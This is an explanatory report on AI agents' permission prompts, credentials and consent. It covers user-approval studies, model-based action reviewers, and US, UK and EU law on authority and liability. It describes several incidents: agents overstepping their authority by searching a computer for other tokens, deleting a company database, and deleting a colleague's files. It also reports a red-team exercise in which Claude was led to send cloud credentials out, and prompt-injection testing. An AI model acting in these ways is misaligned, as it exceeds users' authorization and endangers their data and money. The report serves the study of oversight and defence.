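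### What a prompt for a new key should state

Most approval prompts describe an action the user can judge at the time, such as running a test or sending a message. But the consequences of creating a key depend on details the prompt may not show. For instance, to judge a request that shows only the AWS command for creating a key, a person must already know what the AWS user it names can do and how long the key will last.

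The cases of PocketOS and of Leila, whose agent made a key for one sales report, suggest that a prompt should state five details. This list is inferred from those cases and the rules for keys described earlier, not taken from a published standard.

| Detail | What Leila might read | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Service and account | Your payments service, live shop account | She thinks the key is for a test account |
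| Scope | Read sales totals; no refunds or customer records | A key for one job can do others, as PocketOS's token for domain names could delete storage |
| Expiry | Stops working in one hour | The key still works a year later |
| Who will hold the key | Your vault, not the agent or the project folder | A contractor receives the key along with the folder |
| How to revoke it | Delete "sales report, March" in the account settings | She can't tell which key to remove |

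Among the products above, Link's payment requests come closest to this, although they are for purchases, not API keys. The user approves a named amount and seller, and the agent that asked receives a credential that works once. Disconnecting an agent in the Link app cancels its outstanding requests and cards. OAuth consent screens cover part of the list by naming the application and its scopes. ChatGPT's card and Claude Code's prompt are more general, so they may show when a key expires or where it is stored only if the proposed action mentions it.

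Approval should also happen on a screen that the agent cannot write to or operate. Otherwise, a misled agent might describe a full-access key as read-only or approve the request itself. Claude Code's classifier guards against a related problem by blocking the agent from operating the product's own interface. Link's fingerprint check makes it much harder for software to answer for the user, and GitHub's repeated sign-in can do the same.

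The details on the consent screen also need to come from a reliable source. Leila's payments service has the scope and expiry of the key it is about to create, but no information about whether the agent will put the key in a vault or a plain file. The software around the agent may have that information but has to rely on the service for the scope. Link avoids the problem because it both shows the request and issues the credential, so it can make the credential match what the user approved.

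With automatic review, Leila might never see a prompt. Claude Code's classifier would probably block a command that printed her new key. Anthropic says a user can clear many blocks by approving the action in the conversation. The approval has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "You can create a key" would probably not be enough. Leila would have to know what was risky about the key before she could approve the command, and the notification may show only the name of the rule that blocked it.

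With browser agents, it is less clear what the user has approved. Claude in Chrome prohibits account creation and requires explicit permission for "granting authorizations", but Anthropic does not specify in its guide whether creating an API key in an existing account counts as an authorization. If it doesn't, a user who chose "Always allow actions on this site" for a payments service could have approved every key the agent creates there.

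## Does asking the user for approval prevent unwanted actions?

Asking the user for approval prevents some unwanted actions. In three experiments from 2026, people who saw ordinary approval prompts refused between 14% and 60% of the unwanted or dangerous actions and approved the rest.

Asking users for approval was a problem on phones before it was one for agents. Android once showed users a list of permissions when they installed an application. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to such lists or understood them. Smartphones now mostly ask when an application needs something, such as the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that this suits phones because each application needs only a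 handful of permissions. An agent may need several pieces of data to answer a single request.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Researchers have since cited the figure as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%.

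If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user should approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

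The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, because nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It does not report whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. But the refusal rate was low even when the dangerous prompt came early.

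Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### When users write the rules in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people are better protected when they decide what to allow before the agent starts. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were required for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

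Yan compared three designs:

- **Approval of each action:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** a model allowed eight of the required actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

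| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead under all three designs.

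The model in this experiment only reduced the number of prompts and never blocked an action itself. People made the final decision on every overreach action it referred to them, so the result doesn't show how well a model would do if it replaced the user.

#### Why the rules gave less protection

The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already working. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Ask" rules prompted them about 199 of these, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and "never" rules blocked the other 31. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

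People who had written rules were also more likely to approve each of the seven actions when a prompt appeared.

| Overreach action | Approved, with approval of each action | Approved, with model review | Approved, with an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
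| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of this gap exists because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, so the more permissive participants answered them. That can't explain the lower protection overall, because the 39.6% in the earlier table includes everyone in the group and everything their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that any request reaching them has already passed a check, but Yan did not test this.

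Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Many travellers would be glad that the assistant called the airport, even though nobody had asked it to. Participants' earlier answers are better evidence of a problem. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how the assistant should handle several example actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" for an overreach action later received a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved the action.

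A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without stopping any required ones, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and the same rule could easily block required actions at other times. Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how much overreach they had blocked.

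The experiment took about 11 minutes and didn't put participants' own money or data at risk. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the standing-rules group, but the result was similar among the first 94 participants, whom the software had assigned at random. More importantly for this report, none of the seven overreach actions involved a password or other credential. People might be more careful with a password than with the money for a lounge pass, but they might approve the use of an API key more readily because they don't know what it can do.

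### What software practitioners say they do

Programmers should be better placed to judge an agent's requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believe they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

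These answers and Anthropic's 93% could both be accurate. The survey counted people who use various products, whereas Anthropic counted prompts in one product, and a person who reads every request could still approve 93% of them. Anthropic's experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt the self-reports, because most of its testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A third of the survey's respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher.

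Respondents were much stricter about secrets and powerful access:

- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information.
- 56.1% would never give it administrator rights over the computer.

Several interviewees specifically ruled out sharing passwords, tokens and other credentials. However, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to approve a request if it was only to read something, and an agent can get a password just by reading a settings file. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in a file. A developer who refuses to share credentials could approve a request like "read the project's configuration" without realizing that it exposes a credential.

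Refusing a request may not prevent the unwanted action either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An agent denied access to a password file might reasonably continue without the password, or it might look for the password elsewhere. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach, such as anything that requires their password.

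The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, and they reported their own behaviour. People with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to reply.

### How approval fails in real use

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. Some cases involved both.

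Even an expert may learn very little from an approval prompt that shows only a command. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt carefully does not help unless the user also opens the script.

The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post publicly about an approval prompt that worked. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to 218 cases and the model's behaviour to 168, so users were not the most common cause.

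Among the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 17% involved leaked secrets. Users can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't undo a leak, so Zhong and colleagues propose a file system, YoloFS, that treats changes and sensitive reads differently. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them at the end, so most commands don't need a prompt. However, it prompts the user before the agent reads something sensitive, such as the private key for a remote server.

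On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. YoloFS can't unsend an email or cancel an API key that an agent created on a website, so those actions would still need a check beforehand.

### Predicting what the user would choose

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer some requests on the user's behalf. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with various services. The researchers used these decisions to build a system that predicts a person's choices from their own history and the choices of similar people.

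The system was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence answers. Without any history for a user, it was right 66.9% of the time. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised this by 10.8 points.

A system can accurately predict a user's choice even when that choice is a bad one. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task did not need. When participants mistakenly thought the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those answers could repeat the mistake without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises a similar concern, that approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline more than a lasting preference.

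People were more cautious with sensitive information, sometimes too cautious for the task. They withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the service needed it. This suggests that a system should not infer a rule for sharing passwords from someone's willingness to share meeting details.

### Letting a model review the actions

Claude Code's auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one example from Anthropic's internal records, an agent ran into a sign-in error and began searching the computer for other tokens.

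The 83% catch rate comes from a test on only 52 real actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine (17%). With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out unwanted actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

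Independent researchers got much worse results on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, 128 tasks that state the user's goal but leave its limits unclear. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of three products.

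| What the model reviewed | Product | Unwanted actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment | Claude Code | 89% |
| 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | Claude Code | 83% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | Claude Code | 19% overall, 30% of those it reviewed |
| Ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | Claude Code | 46% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | Qwen Code | 20% |
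| Ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | Codex | 7% |

The overall April figure is lower because more than a third of the agents' changes were edits to project files, which Claude Code does not send to the reviewer. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they chose ambiguous tasks.

The November study explains most of the misses. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old test files without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files and the reviewer approves, because nothing in the request forbids it. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help.

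Stating the rule did help. With a sentence such as "delete only files owned by Alex" added, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules included, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. However, the added rules were complete and correct, whereas a real user might forget one.

The user who asked for the deletion has an advantage here because they know whose files they meant. They could catch the mistake if the approval prompt named the files' owner and they read it. Neither study tested people on these tasks, so Anthropic's comparison on obvious dangers doesn't show who would do better on ambiguous ones.

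Even when instructions are clear, a reviewer can misjudge an action if the user has been fooled. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. This matched the user's instructions, so a reviewer looking for departures from them had little to object to. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's access to files and network connections would have stopped the attack.

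Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The tests came from an outside company that Anthropic had hired, and Willison (2026), a software developer, would like more independent confirmation. Even without auto mode, the attacks' average success rate against the newest Claude models was only 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence of how much the review contributed.

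Anthropic examined the actions that auto mode should have blocked but didn't, and found that the reviewing model had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

### Do rare and specific prompts work better?

Defenders of approval prompts can argue that most products implement them badly. A user might read one clear prompt a day, even if they ignore the fiftieth vague one in an hour. There is fairly good evidence for making prompts more specific, but only weak evidence for making them less frequent.

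Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary approval prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

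Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The most detailed one repeated the user's original instruction and explained that the attachment contained data from the full invoices.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
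| The action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. In ordinary work, dangerous requests are much rarer and people are thinking about other things.

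Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, twice as long as 100 short ones. Few people would accept that, so detailed prompts are practical only if the agent asks less often.

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in Yan's experiment. Model review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people approved 46% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% when they saw every request. Anthropic's testers became less careful as they saw more prompts, which supports asking less often, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start. Anthropic also found that a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but did not report whether users paid more attention to the remaining ones.

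The most encouraging sign is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it begins work, compared with only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently don't approve everything out of habit. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't show that users would notice a security problem.

None of these experiments tested an approval prompt that appears rarely and gives details about a credential. Such a prompt would also have to make sense to people who can't read commands. Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge technical commands and that fixed limits should protect them instead.

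## What can a user's consent not authorize?

A user can understand an approval prompt and still approve something they have no right to allow. Consent gives permission only when the person has authority over the account or data, knows what they are agreeing to, limits what the agent may do, and can withdraw consent. Maria's request to change one flight meets these conditions because the booking is hers, she knows what changing a flight involves, the job ends with the new booking, and she can stop the agent before it pays.

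These conditions draw on several areas of law, most of which predate AI agents. For example, EU data protection law requires a company that relies on someone's consent to make the request specific and to let the person withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

### Accounts and data that belong to someone else

An employee usually has permission to use a work account but not to decide who else may use it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as the Power Ventures case, summarizes how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, had applied the law to employees. In one case, an employee who was planning a rival business opened confidential information and sent emails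 to himself and his wife. He did not violate the CFAA, because his employer still allowed him to use its computers. He would have violated it if he had signed in after leaving the company, even if his password still worked.

An employee can't authorize access that the employer has withdrawn. In United States v. Nosal (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former employee of a recruitment firm whose associates had used a current employee's password to search the firm's database. The current employee had agreed to this, but the firm had withdrawn his and his associates' access, and she had no power to restore it.

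Neither case involved an AI agent, and the question is harder when an employer has said nothing about agents. Suppose a bookkeeper lets an agent sign in to her firm's payroll system with her own login. She is allowed to read the payroll, so the agent sees nothing she couldn't. In an earlier appeal in the Nosal case, the court held that people don't violate the CFAA merely by breaking rules on how they may use information they have permission to see. The bookkeeper could still lose her job if company policy forbids outside AI tools.

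Shared vaults create the same problem in smaller organizations. If Leila gives her accountant access to the shop's vault, the accountant may be able to release the bank login to an agent. The password manager can verify that the accountant approved the request, but not whether Leila would have agreed. To prevent this, she would need a separate vault or a rule that stops members from using certain logins with agents.

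Most accounts also contain information about other people. Maria's inbox contains messages from friends who never agreed to let an AI company process them. EU and UK data protection law exempts purely personal activities, so Maria is unlikely to break it by asking an agent to summarize her email. The exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the agent, or Leila's use of her shop's customer records. If the law applies to her shop, Leila needs a lawful reason to let an agent read those records and normally a contract with any company that processes them for her, and clicking "allow" provides neither.

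### When the service refuses the agent

Maria controls her account at an online shop, but it runs on computers that the shop controls. Two cases in the Ninth Circuit concern outside companies that had a customer's permission to access an account after the service had forbidden it.

#### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on the user's Facebook profile. The campaign produced more than 60,000 emails to outside addresses, as well as messages inside Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter on 1 December telling it to stop, then blocked its IP address. Power switched to other IP addresses and continued.

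The Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA, but only by continuing after it received the letter. Until then, Power had Facebook's implied permission. The court concluded from its earlier cases that a person can violate the CFAA by using a computer without any permission or after the owner has explicitly revoked permission, but that breaching a website's terms of use is not enough by itself.

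The users' consent did count under a different law. Facebook also accused Power of sending misleading marketing emails, but lost that claim partly because users had agreed to share the promotion. Users who clicked to share it allowed Power to send invitations in their names but could not authorize it to access Facebook's computers again.

The court compared the situation to borrowing a friend's jewellery from a bank's safe deposit box. If the borrower arrives carrying a shotgun and the bank orders him out, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's to reach the box. A legal commentary, *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), criticizes the analogy for lacking nuance. Most agents do not resemble an armed visitor, and the analogy doesn't address whether a bank could turn away a harmless visitor for business reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October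 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Power Ventures, Inc. v. Facebook, Inc* (2017).

#### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorized to use the Amazon store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

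In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court paused her order before it took effect.

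At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers (Stockopedia carries the report). On 4 August, the three judges, including Tung, settled on a different description and cancelled the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read that word to mean a person or organization. It called the Assistant a tool. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the technical facts that the court relied on:

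- The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon.
- The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers.
- The servers send back instructions on where to click.
- Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

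The Amazon decision leaves in place the rule that a service can revoke an outside company's permission. The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon, so it did not have to decide whether a customer's consent overrides a service's refusal. In Power Ventures, the court had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook and asked only whether Power had permission.

The court also limited its ruling to the facts of this case: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, not who should win after a trial. Courts outside the nine western states don't have to follow the ruling. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to such agents.

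Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The accusation is unproven, but it matters because the August ruling depends on a particular account of how Comet works.

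The outcome of a similar case could therefore depend on where the browser runs. Ropes & Gray advises developers that the result might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. On that reasoning, Claude in Chrome on Maria's own Mac resembles Comet. An agent in one of Browserbase's cloud browsers might not, even with the same permission from Maria, because its requests come from Browserbase's computers.

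#### The customer's choice and the service's control

Supporters of the customer's right to choose an assistant argue that an agent does only what the customer could do by hand. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at a checkout. The digital rights group EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organizations supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). They point out that Comet keeps the user's Amazon password on the user's device and handles cookies as other browsers do. They warn that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would give companies "veto power" over how the public uses their websites.

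A service may use that power to protect its profits. Perplexity accuses Amazon of blocking a way around its own advertising, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court wrote that the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

Amazon replies that an agent does more than an ordinary browser, and notes that Perplexity has described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argues that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (summarized in MLex, 2026). The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

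Amazon's security argument is partly right because a customer who accepts the risk of an agent's mistake doesn't bear all of that risk. The shop has to deal with wrong orders, disputed payments and stolen accounts. If an agent hides what it is, the shop also loses a way to distinguish it from a thief. But a shop that can identify agents to apply extra checks can also exclude a competitor's agent for no security reason. A fair rule would probably require agents to identify themselves and limit the grounds on which a large service may refuse them, but current US hacking law does neither.

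#### Blocking agents through contracts

The August ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that unauthorized agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

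Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, Constantin's account shows that this answers only Amazon's objection about credentials. Hiding Maria's password from an agent doesn't mean the shop has permitted the agent to use her account.

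Maria may be the one in breach, because she agreed to Amazon's terms when she opened her account and Meta may not have. Commenting in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not responsible. If courts enforce every website's ban, he says, people could face serious legal trouble for not checking the rules of each site they visited, but if courts ignore such bans, a service's clearly stated wishes count for little.

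Contract claims can be costly. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public profiles, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. But hiQ collected data on a large scale and used fake profiles. A shop would be more likely to close Maria's account than to sue her over a shoe purchase.

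### Tasks that nobody can describe in advance

Maria can describe a flight change before it happens, but if she asks an agent to "sort out my travel budget", neither of them can predict whether the work will involve cancelling a hotel, opening a bank account or reading three years of email. She has agreed to a goal, and the agent will choose the means later.

It is reasonable to assume she has also agreed to the ordinary steps a person would expect, such as reading her travel bookings. She hasn't agreed to steps that would surprise her, even if they help. Deleting PocketOS's database was one such step. But an agent has to recognize which steps would be surprising, and the tests described earlier show that models and their reviewers often fail to do this.

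Broader wording doesn't solve the problem. If Maria writes "do whatever it takes", the agent can cite her words to justify almost any action, but she knows less about what she is approving than if she had named one booking. Her words suggest impatience more than a decision about her bank account. Permission for a long task is more meaningful if it sets a few firm limits, such as a maximum price, and requires the agent to ask again before steps it can't undo.

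A user may be responsible for an action they never agreed to. Under ordinary agency law, a human assistant's purchase can bind a customer if the customer's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the assistant had authority. A company that sold the wrong domain name to an AI agent could make a similar argument, since the order came through the customer's account with a valid payment. The customer would then have a complaint against the agent's developer. In the Amazon case, the appeals court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

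### Sub-agents and later holders of a key

Suppose Maria lets an AI travel agent read her calendar, and it passes the flight search to another company's agent. Even if a token names both agents, Maria has agreed only to the first. She may have chosen the first company because she trusts how it handles data, and she may never have heard of the other.

Under the law on human agents, a person who acts for someone else generally can't delegate the job without permission, although permission can be implied when such delegation is normal in the trade. Maria might reasonably expect a travel company's agent to use a flight search service, but she would not expect it to send her whole calendar to a company that sells advertising. When users give an agent permission, they could specify which kinds of third parties it may use.

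If a service has validly revoked a company's permission, the company can't get around this by asking another company's agent to sign in for it. The Ninth Circuit wrote in Power Ventures that "the enlisting of a third party to aid in access" doesn't excuse someone whose permission the owner has revoked.

People who find a credential later have an even weaker claim to the original permission. The contractor who received Leila's old sales-report key never had her consent to read her customers' records. The service will accept a request made with the key, but as with the former employee's password, that doesn't show the request is authorized.

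### Who pays when the agent loses money

A customer who agrees to let an agent use a bank account may also give up some protection. In the US, Regulation E protects consumers in electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, including debit card payments. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive have similar aims but treat shared access differently.

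| What happens | US Regulation E | UK and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card or code | The customer usually loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, or $500 if they tell it later. Ignoring a bank statement for 60 days can cost more | The customer usually loses at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU |
| Someone to whom the customer gave access spends more than agreed | The customer bears the loss | The result depends on whether the customer consented to the payment and how they looked after their password |
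| The customer no longer trusts that person | The customer has to tell the bank that the person's authority has ended | The customer has to report the misuse, and is then usually not liable for later payments |

Lawmakers wrote these rules for people who lend a card or lose a password. The application to AI agents described here is an interpretation of the rules' wording, not a regulator's decision.

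Suppose Maria lets an agent use her US bank account to pay a $90 bill, and it sends $900 to the wrong company. Regulation E protects her only if someone else started the transfer without authority. If the agent's developer counts as a person to whom she gave access, the official commentary makes her fully liable even though the agent exceeded its instructions. If the agent counts as a tool, as Comet's Assistant did under the CFAA, her bank can argue that she made the payment herself. She could lose under either reading, and the bank would then not have to refund her, though she might recover the money from the company that received it or from the developer.

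A vault doesn't clearly change this. Maria could say that she never gave the agent her password, because 1Password filled it in. The bank could answer that she knowingly gave the agent control of the account, which had the same effect.

The argument changes if an attacker planted the instruction to pay. The commentary to Regulation E protects a customer when a thief obtains the card or password through fraud or robbery, but an attacker who misleads an agent may never obtain either. The case also resembles a scam in which the victim sends the money personally, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers for losses to bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000. That rule is about people whom a criminal has deceived, and it doesn't clearly cover a deceived agent.

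Under the UK and EU rules, Maria would have a better argument about the $900 mistake. A payment counts as authorized only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, and the bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the right password. However, customers must take reasonable steps to keep passwords and codes safe, and a customer who breaches that duty deliberately or through gross negligence can lose the whole amount. A bank might argue that pasting a password into a chat is such a breach, but it would have a weaker case against a customer whose password manager kept the password hidden.

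The UK and the EU let customers use licensed companies to start payments from their bank accounts. If such a company makes an unauthorized payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company. If an agent signs in through the bank's ordinary website, the customer's approval doesn't make the agent a licensed payment service.

The bank may also stop the agent before it makes a payment. Banks commonly check whether a sign-in matches the customer's usual device, location and behaviour. An agent in a cloud browser could differ in all three, as could a thief with a stolen password. If the bank locks the account, Maria's approval in the agent's application won't help, because the bank never received it. She would have to contact the bank herself, and its terms may forbid her to share access.

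### Who accepts the terms when an agent opens an account

A contract binds people and organizations, so an agent can't accept terms on its own behalf, but it can click "accept" for someone else. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software took part in making it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions or the terms.

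That much is settled, and businesses have relied on it for automated orders for years. What counts as "attributable" is less clear when an agent chooses its own steps. If Sam asks a coding agent to publish a website, he can expect it to need a hosting account with standard terms. He would have a much stronger objection if the agent signed him up for a two-year contract, but the host could reply that Sam chose the agent and gave it a way to pay.

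Sam also needs the authority to accept the host's terms. If he is building a hairdresser's booking website, he can accept them for himself, but he needs the owner's permission to bind the business. Similarly, an employee needs the employer's permission to have an agent open an account in the employer's name.

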